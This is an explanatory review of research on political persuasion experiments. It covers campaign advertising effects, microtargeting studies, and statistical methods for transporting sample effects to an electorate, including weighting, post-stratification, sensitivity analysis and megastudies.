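The main rival theory, motivated reasoning, holds that people process information to reach the conclusions they want. Some of its supporters predicted that contrary evidence would backfire, partly because people rate evidence against their views as poor. Coppock replies that people can dislike a message and still be moved by it. Bayesian sceptics of climate change would also rate a study that contradicted them as poor, because they expect good studies to agree with them. In an influential experiment by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, participants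 chose which arguments about gun control to read, so they may have moved further apart because they read different things.

### Fifty-nine experiments on campaign advertisements

For *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) repeated an experiment throughout the 2016 US presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks between March and election day, 1,000 or 2,000 members of YouGov's panel watched current campaign advertisements or, as a control, one for car insurance. They then rated the candidates on a five-point scale and said how they would vote. The researchers made 59 comparisons using 49 advertisements and 34,000 people, and weighted the sample to resemble the country.

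On average, an advertisement moved a candidate's favourability by 0.049 points in the intended direction. It moved vote intention by 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.7, so the true average could be zero.

Results varied from week to week, but some variation is inevitable when each week has a new sample. The researchers used a random-effects meta-analysis to estimate how much true effects varied beyond this noise. The standard deviation of true effects was 0.07 points for favourability and 2 percentage points for the vote. When they also divided respondents by party and by whether they lived in a battleground state, the figures were 0.15 points and 2 percentage points.

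The effects of different advertisements vary little in absolute terms, since even one two standard deviations above average would shift vote intention by less than 5 percentage points. But the variation is large compared with the average effect. If true effects follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.7 percentage points and a standard deviation of 2, about 95% of them lie between −3.3 and 4.7 points, so the average would be a poor forecast for any particular advertisement.

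The study also compared kinds of message, sender, context and receiver.

| Comparison | Difference in effect on favourability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Message: attack minus promotional | −0.017 | 0.046 |
| Sender: outside group minus candidate's campaign | −0.012 | 0.043 |
| Context: general election minus primaries | 0.123 | 0.067 |
| Context: battleground states minus others | −0.008 | 0.033 |
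| Receiver: Democrats minus Republicans | 0.035 | 0.035 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the standard errors are large for effects this small. The 95% confidence interval for the attack-advertisement difference runs from about −0.11 to 0.07, while the average effect is only 0.05. The data rule out a large difference in scale points, but one kind of advertisement could still work well and the other hardly at all.

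Respondents' party mattered more when the researchers separated advertisements by which side they favoured. Pro-Democratic advertisements moved Democrats' vote intentions 2.7 pp in the intended direction, and pro-Republican ones moved them 2.3 pp in the wrong direction. The second figure could be due to chance, but the 5 pp gap between them is nearly three times its standard error. Republicans showed no corresponding pattern. If the Democratic result is real, a convenience sample with too many Democrats would overstate the effect of pro-Democratic advertisements and understate that of pro-Republican ones.

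Selective publication of the 59 results could have made the advertisements' effects seem to differ widely. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck point out that if journals had published only the statistically significant effects on favourability, readers would have seen three negative results and one large positive one. Theorists could then have invented explanations for the difference, when most of it was probably noise.

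### How many people it takes to find a difference

A study needs far more participants to detect a difference in effect between groups than to detect an average effect. Suppose an experiment gives half its n participants the message. The standard error of the average effect, in SD units, is about 2/√n. The standard error of the difference between the effects on two equal-sized groups, such as men and women, is about 4/√n, because each group has half the people and both estimates are uncertain.

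A researcher needs about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that a message has an average effect of 0.1 SD. The researcher needs about 50,000 to have the same chance of detecting a difference between two groups if the message moves one by 0.125 SD and the other by 0.075 SD. With only 3,100, an estimated difference of zero would still be compatible with effects of 0.17 SD in one group and 0.03 SD in the other.

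Even large collections of experiments can have this problem. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) uses an archive of over 500,000 respondents, but they are spread over 146 experiments, an average of about 3,400 each. Pooling experiments can show whether women respond more than men across many messages, but it is less informative about any particular message.

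### Other countries and other speakers

Most of this evidence is American. In *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States*, Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2024) ran four well-known international relations experiments in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States. One tested whether the public punishes leaders who back down from threats, and another tested whether people are less willing to attack a democracy. The other two concerned international law and foreign investment. The researchers used the same treatments and questions in every country, at the same time and through one survey supplier.

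The findings mostly held, although one experiment failed to replicate in one of the countries. People with very different backgrounds also responded similarly, which the researchers think explains the agreement between countries. But they counted a result as generalizing if it was statistically significant and in the expected direction, so significant effects of 12 percentage points in one country and 3 in another would both count as successes. The study is good evidence for transporting the direction of these effects but weak evidence for transporting their size.

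Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) tested whether persuasion depends on the speaker resembling the listener in *Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations*, using eight American experiments with 6,139 observations. In six of them, canvassers went door to door to talk about transgender rights, immigration or abortion. In the other two, Democrats and Republicans talked on video calls. Conversation partners were paired at random or nearly so.

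The canvassers' conversations changed attitudes by about 0.10 SD on average. Sharing a race with the canvasser added 0.007 SD, with a standard error of 0.028, although 80% of the academics and campaign workers surveyed had expected it to help. The confidence interval reaches 0.06 SD, so a moderate benefit remains possible. Only 5% of pairs matched on race, gender and age together, too few to show much about the effect of matching on all three.

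### Where groups can be expected to differ

The most predictable differences between groups come from the scale used to measure their responses. Someone who already rates a policy 7 out of 7 cannot go higher, so a message may strengthen their support without changing their answer. The same problem affects votes. In an invented example, support for a candidate follows a bell curve in every group, and people vote for the candidate if their support is above a fixed line. A message that raises everyone's support by a tenth of a standard deviation then adds about 4 percentage points to the candidate's vote share in an evenly split group, but less than 2 points in a group where 90% already planned to vote for the candidate.

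| Share voting for the candidate before | Share after | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.1% | 1.1 pp |
| 50% | 54.0% | 4.0 pp |
| 90% | 91.6% | 1.6 pp |

Underlying opinion moves by the same amount in each group, but the change in vote share is more than three times as large in the evenly divided group as in the one that starts at 5%. Starting opinions can therefore matter to transport when the outcome is a vote, because they influence each group's effect even though they do not enter the formula that combines those effects. A sample made up mostly of one candidate's supporters could underestimate the votes that a message would win in a divided electorate.

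Prior knowledge can also reduce people's response, since they cannot learn what they already know. The policy professionals' smaller response to the flat-tax op-ed fits this explanation, as does the weaker effect of biased search rankings on people who knew the candidates better. The evidence from the advertising experiments is mixed. In one of the four analyses of timing, effects on the vote shrank significantly as the campaign went on. But the estimated effect on favourability was larger in the general election than in the primaries, when voters knew less.

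Party cues are a more serious exception, because they can push people in opposite directions. Coppock notes that when people learn that Republicans in Congress support a bill, Republicans usually become more supportive of it and Democrats less so. As in the Bergan experiment, the sign of the average effect can then depend on who is in the sample.

Real messages often mix cues with arguments. In an imaginary example from Coppock's 2019 draft, a conservative uncle argues at Thanksgiving for a wall on the Mexican border. His progressive relative's support for the wall falls from 2 to 1 out of 100, because the wall now seems more closely linked to people the relative dislikes. But the relative's support for other border security rises from 20 to 25, because some of the uncle's security arguments are persuasive.

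Groups may also interpret the same message differently because they have different background information. If a newspaper endorses a tax plan, most readers may view the plan more favourably, while those who know that the paper's owner would profit may become suspicious. Both responses are consistent with Bayes' rule. Outside experiments, people also choose different news sources, and campaigns send them different advertisements. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) argues that research focused on average effects has neglected targeted groups, and cites a large field experiment in which a social media campaign had no average effect on turnout but affected some subgroups differently. This does not directly contradict Coppock, because turnout is a different outcome from opinion, but a forecast of an election result has to account for both.

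### What matching messages to people can add

One way to judge how much differences between people matter is to use them to target messages. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) did this in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*. According to *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* (MIT News, 2023), they first showed video advertisements about either an immigration bill (the US Citizenship Act of 2021) or universal basic income to more than 23,000 people on Lucid. They then used a machine learning model to predict from the results which advertisement would work best on which people.

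More than 5,000 new participants then saw a randomly chosen advertisement, the one that had performed best overall, or one that the model had matched to them using one to four personal traits. Others saw no advertisement. Matching on a single trait, such as party, was 70% more persuasive than showing everyone the best advertisement. Matching on more traits added nothing. The advantage of matching differed substantially between the two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign.

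Groups can be equally persuadable on average and still respond best to different messages, so a 70% gain from targeting can be consistent with the claim that people respond alike on average. Suppose two equally large parties are shown two advertisements, each of which moves one party by 5.1 points and the other by 0.9. Either advertisement shown to everybody has an average effect of 3 points. Showing each party its better advertisement raises the effect to 5.1 points, a gain of 70%. Neither advertisement backfires, and neither party is more persuadable overall. But each advertisement's effect differs greatly between the parties, so someone transporting the effect of a single advertisement would need to know the party mix.

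Studies that used AI to tailor messages have found less benefit. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024) found that messages GPT-4 wrote for particular readers had no advantage over its best general message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) also found no clear benefit from tailoring. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) found small gains from matching advertisements to personality, but it measured how persuasive people rated the advertisements, and people can be persuaded by a message they rate poorly.

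### The critics' objections

In September 2023, five political scientists discussed Coppock's book in an online chat, which he published as *Conversation Among Critics*. He did not take part, so his answers have to come from his earlier writing.

Diana Mutz asked why parallel movement should give anyone hope of consensus, since two groups that move equally far in the same direction get no closer. Coppock does not predict that they will converge. He argues that the gap between them has other causes, probably group cues and exposure to different information, and that each side can still win some support from the other.

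John Sides and Eunji Kim objected that most political messages contain group cues, which the theory excludes. Sides shared a chart of the parties moving apart on many issues over the years, and asked how much of politics persuasive information dominates. Coppock had acknowledged that cues are powerful and that the boundary is blurry. He also had an example of information working despite a cue, since the flat-tax op-ed moved Democrats on MTurk towards its author's proposal even though it identified him as a Republican. That is a fair reply about whether arguments can work, but it doesn't answer Sides's question about how much of politics they dominate.

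James Druckman argues that the experiments do not rule out motivated reasoning and that they leave out traits such as people's motivation and ability to think about a message. Andrew Little adds that motivated reasoning may weaken the effect of information without reversing it, so the absence of backfire would be poor evidence against it. Coppock largely concedes the point about mechanisms, writing that his experiments show whether information changes attitudes but not how, and that the same behaviour can fit either theory. For transporting effect sizes, the mechanism matters less than whether it weakens effects more in some groups than in others.

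Mutz also complained that survey experiments rarely check whether participants believed the information they received. Coppock's advertising study checked whether participants had noticed the message, which doesn't establish that they believed it. Between 92% and 95% of participants in the treated groups said they had seen a campaign advertisement, compared with 2% to 4% in the control groups.

Sides also asked whether it is still persuasion in parallel if a message moves Democrats two or three times as far as Republicans. Coppock answers that modest differences in size seldom matter politically, and that equal movement in underlying opinion can look unequal on a survey scale. This is a reasonable defence of a theory about how people think, but forecasters need the actual effect sizes. A two-to-one difference, like the one in the flat-tax experiment on MTurk, makes the average effect depend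 noticeably on the party mix.

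## Adjusting a sample's effect to fit the electorate

If a message moves some groups more than others, researchers can try to correct for a sample's unusual mix of people. To do this, they need data on the same traits, such as age and party, for both the participants and the electorate. This kind of correction is still uncommon. In *Elements of External Validity*, Egami and Hartman (2023) found that only 11% of the experimental studies in the American Political Science Review from 2015 to 2019 formally analysed external validity in the main text.

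### Two assumptions behind every method

Let X stand for the measured traits, and let S be 1 for people in the sample and 0 for everyone else. Huang (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results*, writes the two assumptions in symbols:

- No missing moderators: Y(1) − Y(0) ⊥ S | X
- Overlap: 0 < P(S = 1 | X) < 1

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the vertical bar means "among people with the same".

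"No missing moderators" means that people with the same measured traits respond to the message the same way whether or not they are in the sample. It concerns only moderators that are more or less common in the sample than in the electorate. *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research*, a set of principles for medical studies, gives the same rule for transporting a difference in risk. Egami and Hartman name political interest as a trait that could break the assumption, because it may influence both who takes part and how they respond. In the nine-platform comparison's "welfare" experiment, weighting did not bring the less representative samples into line with the others, which suggests that the assumption can fail in practice.

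Overlap means that every kind of voter has some chance of taking part. If a survey reaches nobody without internet access, weighting cannot correct for their absence. In a hypothetical example, 15% of voters have no counterpart in the sample, and the message moves the other 85% by 3 points. If the effect on the missing voters could be anything from 0 to 6 points, the population effect lies between 0.85 × 3 + 0.15 × 0 = 2.55 and 0.85 × 3 + 0.15 × 6 = 3.45 points.

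Researchers can check overlap for the traits they measured by looking for empty groups. The experiment itself cannot show whether a moderator is missing.

### Weighting and post-stratification in one example

Suppose researchers run an experiment with 1,000 people and show the message to exactly half of each age group. All the figures are invented.

| Age | Number in sample | Share of electorate | Mean answer without message | Mean answer with message | Effect |
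|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 500 | 25% | 60 | 65 | 5 |
| 35–59 | 400 | 40% | 50 | 53 | 3 |
| 60 and over | 100 | 35% | 40 | 41 | 1 |

Without adjustment, the treated group averages 57.8 and the control group 54.0, so the sample effect is 3.8 points.

*Weighting* starts from each person's chance of being in the sample. Here the weight is the age group's share of the electorate divided by its share of the sample, which gives 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 for the youngest group, 0.4/0.4 = 1 for the middle group and 0.35/0.1 = 3.5 for the oldest. The weighted means are

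- with the message: (250 × 0.5 × 65 + 200 × 1 × 53 + 50 × 3.5 × 41) / 500 = 51.8
- without it: (250 × 0.5 × 60 + 200 × 1 × 50 + 50 × 3.5 × 40) / 500 = 49.0

and the estimated population effect is 2.8 points. With many traits, researchers often use logistic regression to estimate how likely each type of person is to be in the sample, and make the weight proportional to P(S = 0 | X) / P(S = 1 | X). Alternatively, entropy balancing chooses weights that make the sample's average traits match the electorate's. Either approach can fail if it leaves out a combination of traits that matters, such as young people without degrees.

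*Post-stratification* estimates the effect in each group and then averages the effects, weighting each by its group's share of the electorate: 0.25 × 5 + 0.40 × 3 + 0.35 × 1 = 2.8 points. The two methods give the same answer here because half of every age group saw the message. In most experiments, chance makes that proportion vary slightly between groups, so the answers differ a little.

Both methods lose precision, because a few older people have to stand in for a large part of the electorate. The effective sample size measures the loss:

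(sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights = 1,000² / (500 × 0.25 + 400 × 1 + 100 × 12.25) = 571

The adjusted estimate is therefore about as precise as an unweighted estimate from 571 people. If answers within each age group have a standard deviation of 25 points, weighting raises the standard error from 1.58 to 2.09 points, or by 32%. The 95% confidence interval is then 0.7 to 6.9 for the sample effect. For the population effect it is −1.3 to 6.9, which includes zero.

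The 100 oldest participants account for 70% of the adjusted estimate's variance. Recruiting another 100 people over 60 and recalculating the weights would cut its standard error to 1.69, but another 100 people under 35 would cut it only to 2.08.

Post-stratification also requires the electorate's count for each group, and the number of groups grows quickly as characteristics are added. Two sexes, four age bands, five levels of education, three party categories and 50 states make 6,000 combinations. In a sample of 1,000, most of these groups would have no participants, and estimating a group's effect takes both people who received the message and people who didn't.

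### Predicting the effect on each voter

An outcome model can fill in the thin groups. Researchers fit one model to the treated participants' answers and another to the control group's. They then take a file describing the electorate, such as a census sample, and use both models to predict how each person in it would answer. The estimate is the average difference between the predictions:

population effect = (1/N) × sum over the N people in the file of [predicted answer with message − predicted answer without it]

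This works if the models correctly describe how answers depend on the traits. But a model will produce a prediction for anyone, including kinds of people missing from the sample, so a lack of overlap between the sample and the electorate is easy to miss. For example, a straight line fitted to people aged 18 to 60 also gives an effect for an 85-year-old.

Multilevel regression with post-stratification is a popular version of this adjustment, though it is mostly used to estimate levels of opinion. *Survey and Response Quality*, an online textbook chapter, cites Park and colleagues (2004) and Ghitza and Gelman (2013) for the method. The model pulls the estimate for each small group towards what the rest of the data would predict, most strongly where the group has few people in the sample. Researchers then average the group estimates, weighting each by the number of people in that group in the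 electorate.

For treatment effects, this pulling can undo the adjustment. Suppose a researcher fits a multilevel model to the age example and assumes that true effects vary between age groups with a standard deviation of 1 point. The estimated effect on the oldest group has a standard error of 5 points, so the model gives it little weight and moves it from 1.0 to 3.6. The estimated effects on the three groups become 4.0, 3.6 and 3.6 points, and the estimated population effect becomes 3.7 points, close to the unadjusted 3.8. That is a better estimate than 2.8 if age groups respond almost alike. If the true effects are 5, 3 and 1, the model has removed most of a necessary correction. Three age groups contain too little information to determine how much effects vary, so the result depends heavily on what the researcher assumes.

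### Doubly robust estimators

A doubly robust estimator combines an outcome model with weights. It starts with the model's average predicted effect in the electorate, then uses the weighted sample to correct errors in the model's predictions. With large samples, it gives the right answer if either the outcome model or the weights are right.

In the age example, suppose the outcome model wrongly predicts an effect of 3.8 points for everybody. The observed effects differ from this by +1.2, −0.8 and −2.8 points in the three groups. With correct weights, the average error is 0.25 × 1.2 − 0.40 × 0.8 − 0.35 × 2.8 = −1.0, and adding it to 3.8 gives 2.8. If the model instead predicts the three effects correctly, the errors are all zero, so the answer is 2.8 even with bad weights.

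The estimator still fails if a moderator is missing from both its weights and its outcome model. Egami and Hartman generally recommend it, but they prefer an outcome model alone when highly variable weights make the other estimates very noisy. They also see a use for weighted regression, which can gain precision from traits that researchers recorded in the experiment but not in the population.

Egami and Hartman tried all these methods on a door-to-door experiment in Miami, in which David Broockman and Joshua Kalla had found that a ten-minute conversation reduced prejudice against transgender people. The participants were registered voters who had answered a survey, opened the door and answered further surveys. Egami and Hartman adjusted the effects to represent all adults in Florida, using age, sex, race, ideology, religiosity and party. The adjusted effects were similar to the originals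 but mostly less precise. The agreement between methods is mildly reassuring about the models, but it is little evidence about missing moderators, because every method used the same six traits.

### When weighting is worth the noise

In *Worth Weighting?* (2017), Miratrix, Sekhon and colleagues tested whether weights make a practical difference. They used seven YouGov surveys containing 18 randomized treatments, most about partisan politics. Some treatments had several outcomes, and the researchers analysed Democrats and Republicans separately, which produced 92 experiments with 145 to 504 people each.

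Weighting raised the standard errors by 32.1% on average, and the number of statistically significant effects fell from 65 to 52. The researchers found no sign that weighted effects were systematically larger or smaller than unweighted ones, and the difference was not significant in any single experiment.

They advise looking first at the unweighted effect, which offers the best chance of detecting whether a message works. Researchers who need the size of the effect in the population should then calculate the weighted estimate and compare the two. A large gap is a reason to look for moderators and question the weights. They also suggest asking survey firms for data on the respondents they discard. A firm might recruit 1,400 people and deliver 1,000 after dropping the most over-represented, but the other 400 can still make an estimate more precise.

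This evidence is less informative about convenience samples, because YouGov already chooses respondents to resemble the country. Miratrix and colleagues call population inferences from platforms such as MTurk "rather tenuous". The researchers expected party to be a strong moderator, but they analysed the parties separately, so a sample's party mix could not create a gap between the weighted and unweighted effects. No experiment had more than 504 people, so a modest gap would usually go unnoticed.

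In one of their simulations, where effects were closely related to selection, the population effect was 32.6 but the unweighted estimate averaged 40.4. Its 95% confidence interval contained the population effect only 30% of the time. When everyone had the same effect of 30, the weighted and unweighted estimates were both right on average, but weighting raised the standard error from 2.58 to 3.35.

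Whether weighting helps therefore depends on the sample size as well as the bias. If the true effects in the age example are 5, 3 and 1, the unweighted estimate is 1 point too high on average. With 1,000 people, that bias and the standard error combine to give a typical error of √(1² + 1.58²) = 1.87 points, which is smaller than the weighted estimate's 2.09. Because a larger sample reduces noise but not bias, weighting becomes the better choice above about 1,900 participants.

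### Transport diagrams

Adjusting for the wrong traits can make an estimate worse. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complained that researchers readily list threats to generalization but rarely state the assumptions that would permit it. They proposed stating those assumptions in diagrams, where arrows run from causes to effects and a symbol called a selection node points to whatever differs between the two populations.

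According to *Transporting results in an observational epidemiology setting*, an effect transports if the measured traits block every open path from the selection node to the outcome. Suppose a causal diagram has arrows from the message and age to opinion, and a selection node points at age because the sample is younger than the electorate. Measuring age blocks the only path from the selection node to opinion. If a selection node points directly at opinion, perhaps because the target electorate is in the middle of a bitter campaign, no measured trait can block that path.

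*The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) includes a less obvious case, in which two populations have the same ages but differ in how another trait depends on age. Suppose the trait is owning a landline. In the first electorate, 80% of older people and 20% of younger people have one. In the second, 40% and 10% do. Both electorates are half old and half young, and the message moves younger people by 4 points and older people by 2, so the effect is 3 points in each.

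A researcher studying the first electorate would find an effect of 2.4 points among landline owners and 3.6 among everyone else. Landline owners make up 25% of the second electorate, so weighting by landline ownership gives 0.25 × 2.4 + 0.75 × 3.6 = 3.3 points. This adjustment introduces an error, because the unadjusted estimate was already correct.

Diagrams can also lead to unnecessary adjustment. They do not show whether a trait changes the size of an effect, as *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research* points out. An arrow from age to opinion may mean only that older people start with different views. In that case, the sample effect would need no adjustment for age, and weighting by age would only make the estimate noisier.

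Egami and Hartman credit Bareinboim and Pearl (2016) with the first general formal analysis of transport to a new setting. In their formulation, the central assumption is that a person would respond to the message identically in both settings if the context moderators, the features of a setting that change the effect, were the same. But a study in one safe district contains no information about how people respond in a competitive one, whereas a statewide study includes both kinds of district and can weight each properly. For the same reason, if a survey required all its participants to watch the message, weighting the results cannot show how many people would watch it in a campaign.

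### Generalizing only the direction

When the assumptions for transporting an effect's size are not credible, Egami and Hartman suggest asking only whether its direction carries over. Researchers vary the people, messages, outcomes or settings so that the effect they care about should lie between the smallest and largest effects they measure. If it does, and all the measured effects are positive, then the effect they care about is also positive.

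This assumption is fairly safe for groups of people if the experiment covers every group in the electorate. It is harder to defend for outcomes. Lauren Young's experiment on fear and dissent in Zimbabwe used measures that included hypothetical questions and wearing a wristband with a pro-democracy slogan. Egami and Hartman note that the effect on riskier, real-world dissent could be smaller than any of the effects Young measured, in which case the argument would fail.

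Their test also allows for uncertainty in some of the effects. Suppose three outcomes have one-sided p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.06. The test multiplies the smallest by 3, the next by 2 and the largest by 1, then raises any result lower than the one before it to match that one. This gives 0.03, 0.08 and 0.08. At the 5% level, there is evidence that the treatment has a positive effect on at least one outcome, but not enough evidence that it has a positive effect on at least two.

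Egami and Hartman applied this to four experiments by Martin Bisgaard in the United States and Denmark on whether partisans credit the government for good economic news. Bisgaard predicted that good news, compared with bad news, would make the governing party's supporters more likely to hold the government responsible for the economy, and opposition supporters less likely. The test supported the prediction in at least 8 of 12 comparisons for government supporters and 11 of 12 for opposition supporters. Most of the exceptions among government supporters came from Denmark. The argument about direction strictly requires all 12 effects to have the predicted sign, so these results show how widely the pattern holds but don't guarantee it in a new country.

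### How far off an unmeasured moderator can make the sample

A short derivation shows what determines the gap between the sample and population effects. Let r be a person's selection ratio, which is their chance of being in the sample divided by the electorate's average chance. A person with r = 2 is twice as likely as average to take part. Let τ be the message's effect on that person. Taking all averages across the electorate:

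- expected sample effect = average of (r × τ), because people appear in the sample in proportion to r
- population effect = average of τ = (average of r) × (average of τ), because r averages 1
- sample effect − population effect = average of (r × τ) − (average of r) × (average of τ)

The last line is the covariance of r and τ, as in the formula that Miratrix and colleagues give for the bias of an unweighted estimate. A covariance equals a correlation times two standard deviations, so

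sample effect − population effect = correlation(r, τ) × SD(r) × SD(τ)

If the correlation is 0.3, the selection ratio has a standard deviation of 1, and effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, the gap is 0.3 × 1 × 2 = 0.6 points. The selection ratio would have a standard deviation of 1 if half the electorate never took surveys and everyone else was equally likely to take them. If the true population effect were 3 points, the sample effect would be 3.6 points, or 20% too high.

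The gap cannot exceed 2 points in this example because a correlation cannot exceed 1. If any of the three quantities is zero, so is the gap. In the age example, the three quantities are 0.99, 0.65 and 1.54 points, which multiply to the 1-point difference between 3.8 and 2.8.

Researchers know the correlation only for traits they have measured. Even a 2-point standard deviation in effects could be hard to detect. This equals 0.08 SD on a scale where answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, and Coppock's test for varying effects often missed variation of 0.1 SD.

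### Sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis shows how strong an unmeasured moderator would have to be to change a conclusion. *Sensitivity analysis for an unobserved moderator in RCT-to-target-population generalization of treatment effects* (2016) is an early example. In the linear version that Huang describes, the bias is the change in the effect per unit of the moderator, multiplied by the difference between the moderator's averages in the sample and the population. If each point of political interest adds 0.2 points to an effect, and participants average 2 points higher on interest than voters with the same measured traits, the bias is 0.4 points.

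Huang's own method requires no linear model. It compares the weights a researcher used with the ideal weights that would include the missing moderator:

bias = ρ × √[var(w) × R² / (1 − R²) × σ²]

Here var(w) is the variance of the weights used, and R² is the share of the variation in the ideal weights that comes from the omitted moderator. ρ is the correlation between the errors in the weights and the effects on individuals, and σ² is the variance of those effects. The formula extends the covariance result to the imbalance that remains after weighting.

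Huang condenses this into a robustness value between 0 and 1. A value of 0.41 means that the error in the weights would need to explain 41% of the variation in both the ideal weights and people's effects to reduce the estimate to zero. The formula is

robustness value = ½ × [√(a² + 4a) − a], where a = estimate² / (σ² × var(w))

Huang tested the method on an American job-training programme that had run experiments at 16 sites. Among 636 women in Omaha, the programme raised earnings by about $1,110. Weighting them to resemble the women at the other 15 sites changed the estimate to $1,360, with a robustness value of 0.41. To judge whether an omitted moderator could plausibly be that strong, Huang calculated the bias from omitting one as strong as each measured trait. The largest bias, from a moderator as strong as whether a woman was Black, was about $630, less than half the estimate. The actual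 effect at the other sites was $1,250, so the weighted estimate was $110 too high and the unweighted one $140 too low. The weighted estimate correctly indicated that the programme raised earnings there, but weighting barely improved the estimate of the effect's size.

A persuasion experiment can look robust or fragile depending on how much effects are assumed to vary between people. In the age example, the adjusted effect is 2.8 points and the weights have a variance of 0.75. If people's effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, the robustness value is 0.77, and only an extremely strong moderator could eliminate the effect. But researchers cannot observe that standard deviation directly. Judging by the spread of answers alone, it could be as high as about 50 points, if the people with the highest answers without the message had the lowest answers with it. The robustness value would then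 be 0.06. Huang recommends using a cautious upper limit, but one this extreme would make almost any small persuasion effect look fragile. Interpreting the result therefore requires evidence from other experiments on how much responses vary.

Andrews and Oster (2017), in *A Simple Approximation for Evaluating External Validity Bias*, use selection on measured traits as a guide to selection on unmeasured ones. Adjusting for age lowered the effect in the example by 1 point, to 2.8. If, as a rough illustration, unmeasured traits caused the same amount of bias, the population effect would be 1.8 points.

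Devaux and Egami's software package, *exr*, needs no data on the target population. It estimates how effects vary with measured traits, then calculates how different from the sample a population would have to be for its average effect to be zero. It expresses this difference as a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more robust effects. The package provides benchmarks of 0.14 for probability surveys and 0.57 for MTurk samples.

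In the package's worked example, the score is 0.35. The average effect would be zero in a population about a year and a half younger than the sample, with half a year less education and some other small differences. The score falls to 0 when the calculation includes the uncertainty in the sample effect, because that effect was barely distinguishable from zero. The method can also miss fragility caused by an unmeasured moderator.

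### Newer methods for several studies and new settings

*Sensitivity Analysis when Generalizing Causal Effects from Multiple Studies* (2025) shows that Huang's approach still works when researchers pool studies and weight them to a target population. An omitted moderator biases the estimate only through the weights that match participants to the population, as long as it does not also distort the comparison between treated and untreated people.

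Settings usually differ in more ways than there are settings that researchers have studied. To address this, *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) calculates the range of effects in a new setting that are consistent with both the existing experiments and explicit limits on how much each feature of a setting can matter.

Their simplest example can be adapted to elections. Suppose one experiment finds that a message has an effect of 2 points in an election that is neither close nor heavily covered in the news, and another finds an effect of 3.2 points in an election that is both. Closeness and coverage together add 1.2 points, but we cannot tell from these results how much each contributes. If neither factor can change the effect by more than 1 point, closeness must add between 0.2 and 1 point. The effect in a close election with little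 coverage is therefore between 2.2 and 3 points, whereas without that limit it could be any size.

More participants in the same two elections would make the two estimates more precise but would not otherwise narrow that range. A third experiment, in a close election with little coverage, would resolve the remaining ambiguity. In their main application, Boyarsky and colleagues use experiments on small loans in six countries to predict the effect in a seventh. Six countries allow at most five independent comparisons, but the model has nine terms for differences between countries, so at least four combinations of those terms remain unknown however many households take part. Their ranges also depend on the contributions adding together as the model specifies, which the method does not test.

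## Megastudies and the choice of the best message

The adjustments described so far start from the effect of one message. But people who want to persuade voters usually test several messages and use whichever does best. They then have to extrapolate both the ranking of the messages and the size of the winning message's effect to the electorate.

### What a megastudy holds constant

Suppose one team finds that an advertisement about jobs moves opinion by 5 points, and another finds that an advertisement about fairness moves it by 2. The first advertisement may be better, or the first team may have had more attentive participants, an easier question or a quieter week in the news. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025) lists differences that can make separate studies disagree, including recruitment, outcome measures, statistical analysis, location and time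 of year.

A megastudy removes these differences. Researchers recruit one pool of people, randomly assign each person to one of many treatments or to a control group, and ask everyone the same questions over the same period. If A, B and C are the mean answers in two treatment groups and the control group, the difference between the two treatments' effects is

(A − C) − (B − C) = A − B

The control group does not affect the ranking of the treatments. If its members happen to give unusually low answers, every treatment looks better by the same amount.

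Some megastudies measure behaviour in ordinary life. *A Crowdsourced Megastudy of 12 Digital Single-Session Interventions for Depression* (2025) describes one that tested 53 ways of getting 61,293 members of a fitness chain to exercise. The most successful, a small reward for returning after a missed workout, raised weekly visits by up to 27%. The two megastudies below relied mainly on survey answers.

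A megastudy with one pool of people and one outcome cannot show whether another pool or outcome would produce a different winner.

### Twenty-five ways to reduce partisan hostility

The largest political example began as a competition, the Strengthening Democracy Challenge, which Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*. They received 252 ideas from 419 people in 17 countries and chose 25 with help from an expert panel. The survey company Bovitz then recruited 32,059 Democrats and Republicans from opt-in internet panels, using quotas to make the sample match each party's supporters on key demographics.

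The researchers measured three main outcomes on scales from 0 to 100. The measure of partisan animosity combined people's ratings of the other party's supporters with how much of 50 cents they gave to one of those supporters.

| Outcome | Treatments that significantly reduced it | Largest reduction (points) | Treatments that backfired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | 23 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Support for undemocratic practices | 6 | 5.8 | 4 |
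| Support for partisan violence | 5 | 2.8 | 1 |

The treatment that reduced animosity most was a video of British people who disagree about politics but get on well. *Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA* (2026) explains that it was originally a brewery's commercial, in which pairs of strangers assemble furniture, learn about each other's opinions, and then choose to stay and talk over a beer. The video did little to reduce antidemocratic attitudes. The most effective treatment for reducing support for undemocratic practices was telling participants that the other party's supporters backed such practices much less than participants had guessed.

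Another treatment showed countries where democracy had collapsed and then scenes from the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. The treatment reduced support for undemocratic practices by 4.7 points but increased support for violence by 2.3. The most conservative Republicans accounted for the increase, so a convenience sample with few of them could have missed it. Otherwise, Voelkel and colleagues found limited evidence that effects differed between demographic groups or parties, though they warn that the study was too small for subgroup analyses.

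We can roughly estimate how much of each ranking was luck. About 5,600 people were in the main control group. If the rest were split evenly, each treatment had about 1,000 people, and the estimates for 25 treatments with identical effects would still have spread over about 2.5 points by chance. The estimated effects on animosity spread over 11 points, so most of those differences were real. The estimated effects on violence spread over only 5 points, so that ranking is much less trustworthy.

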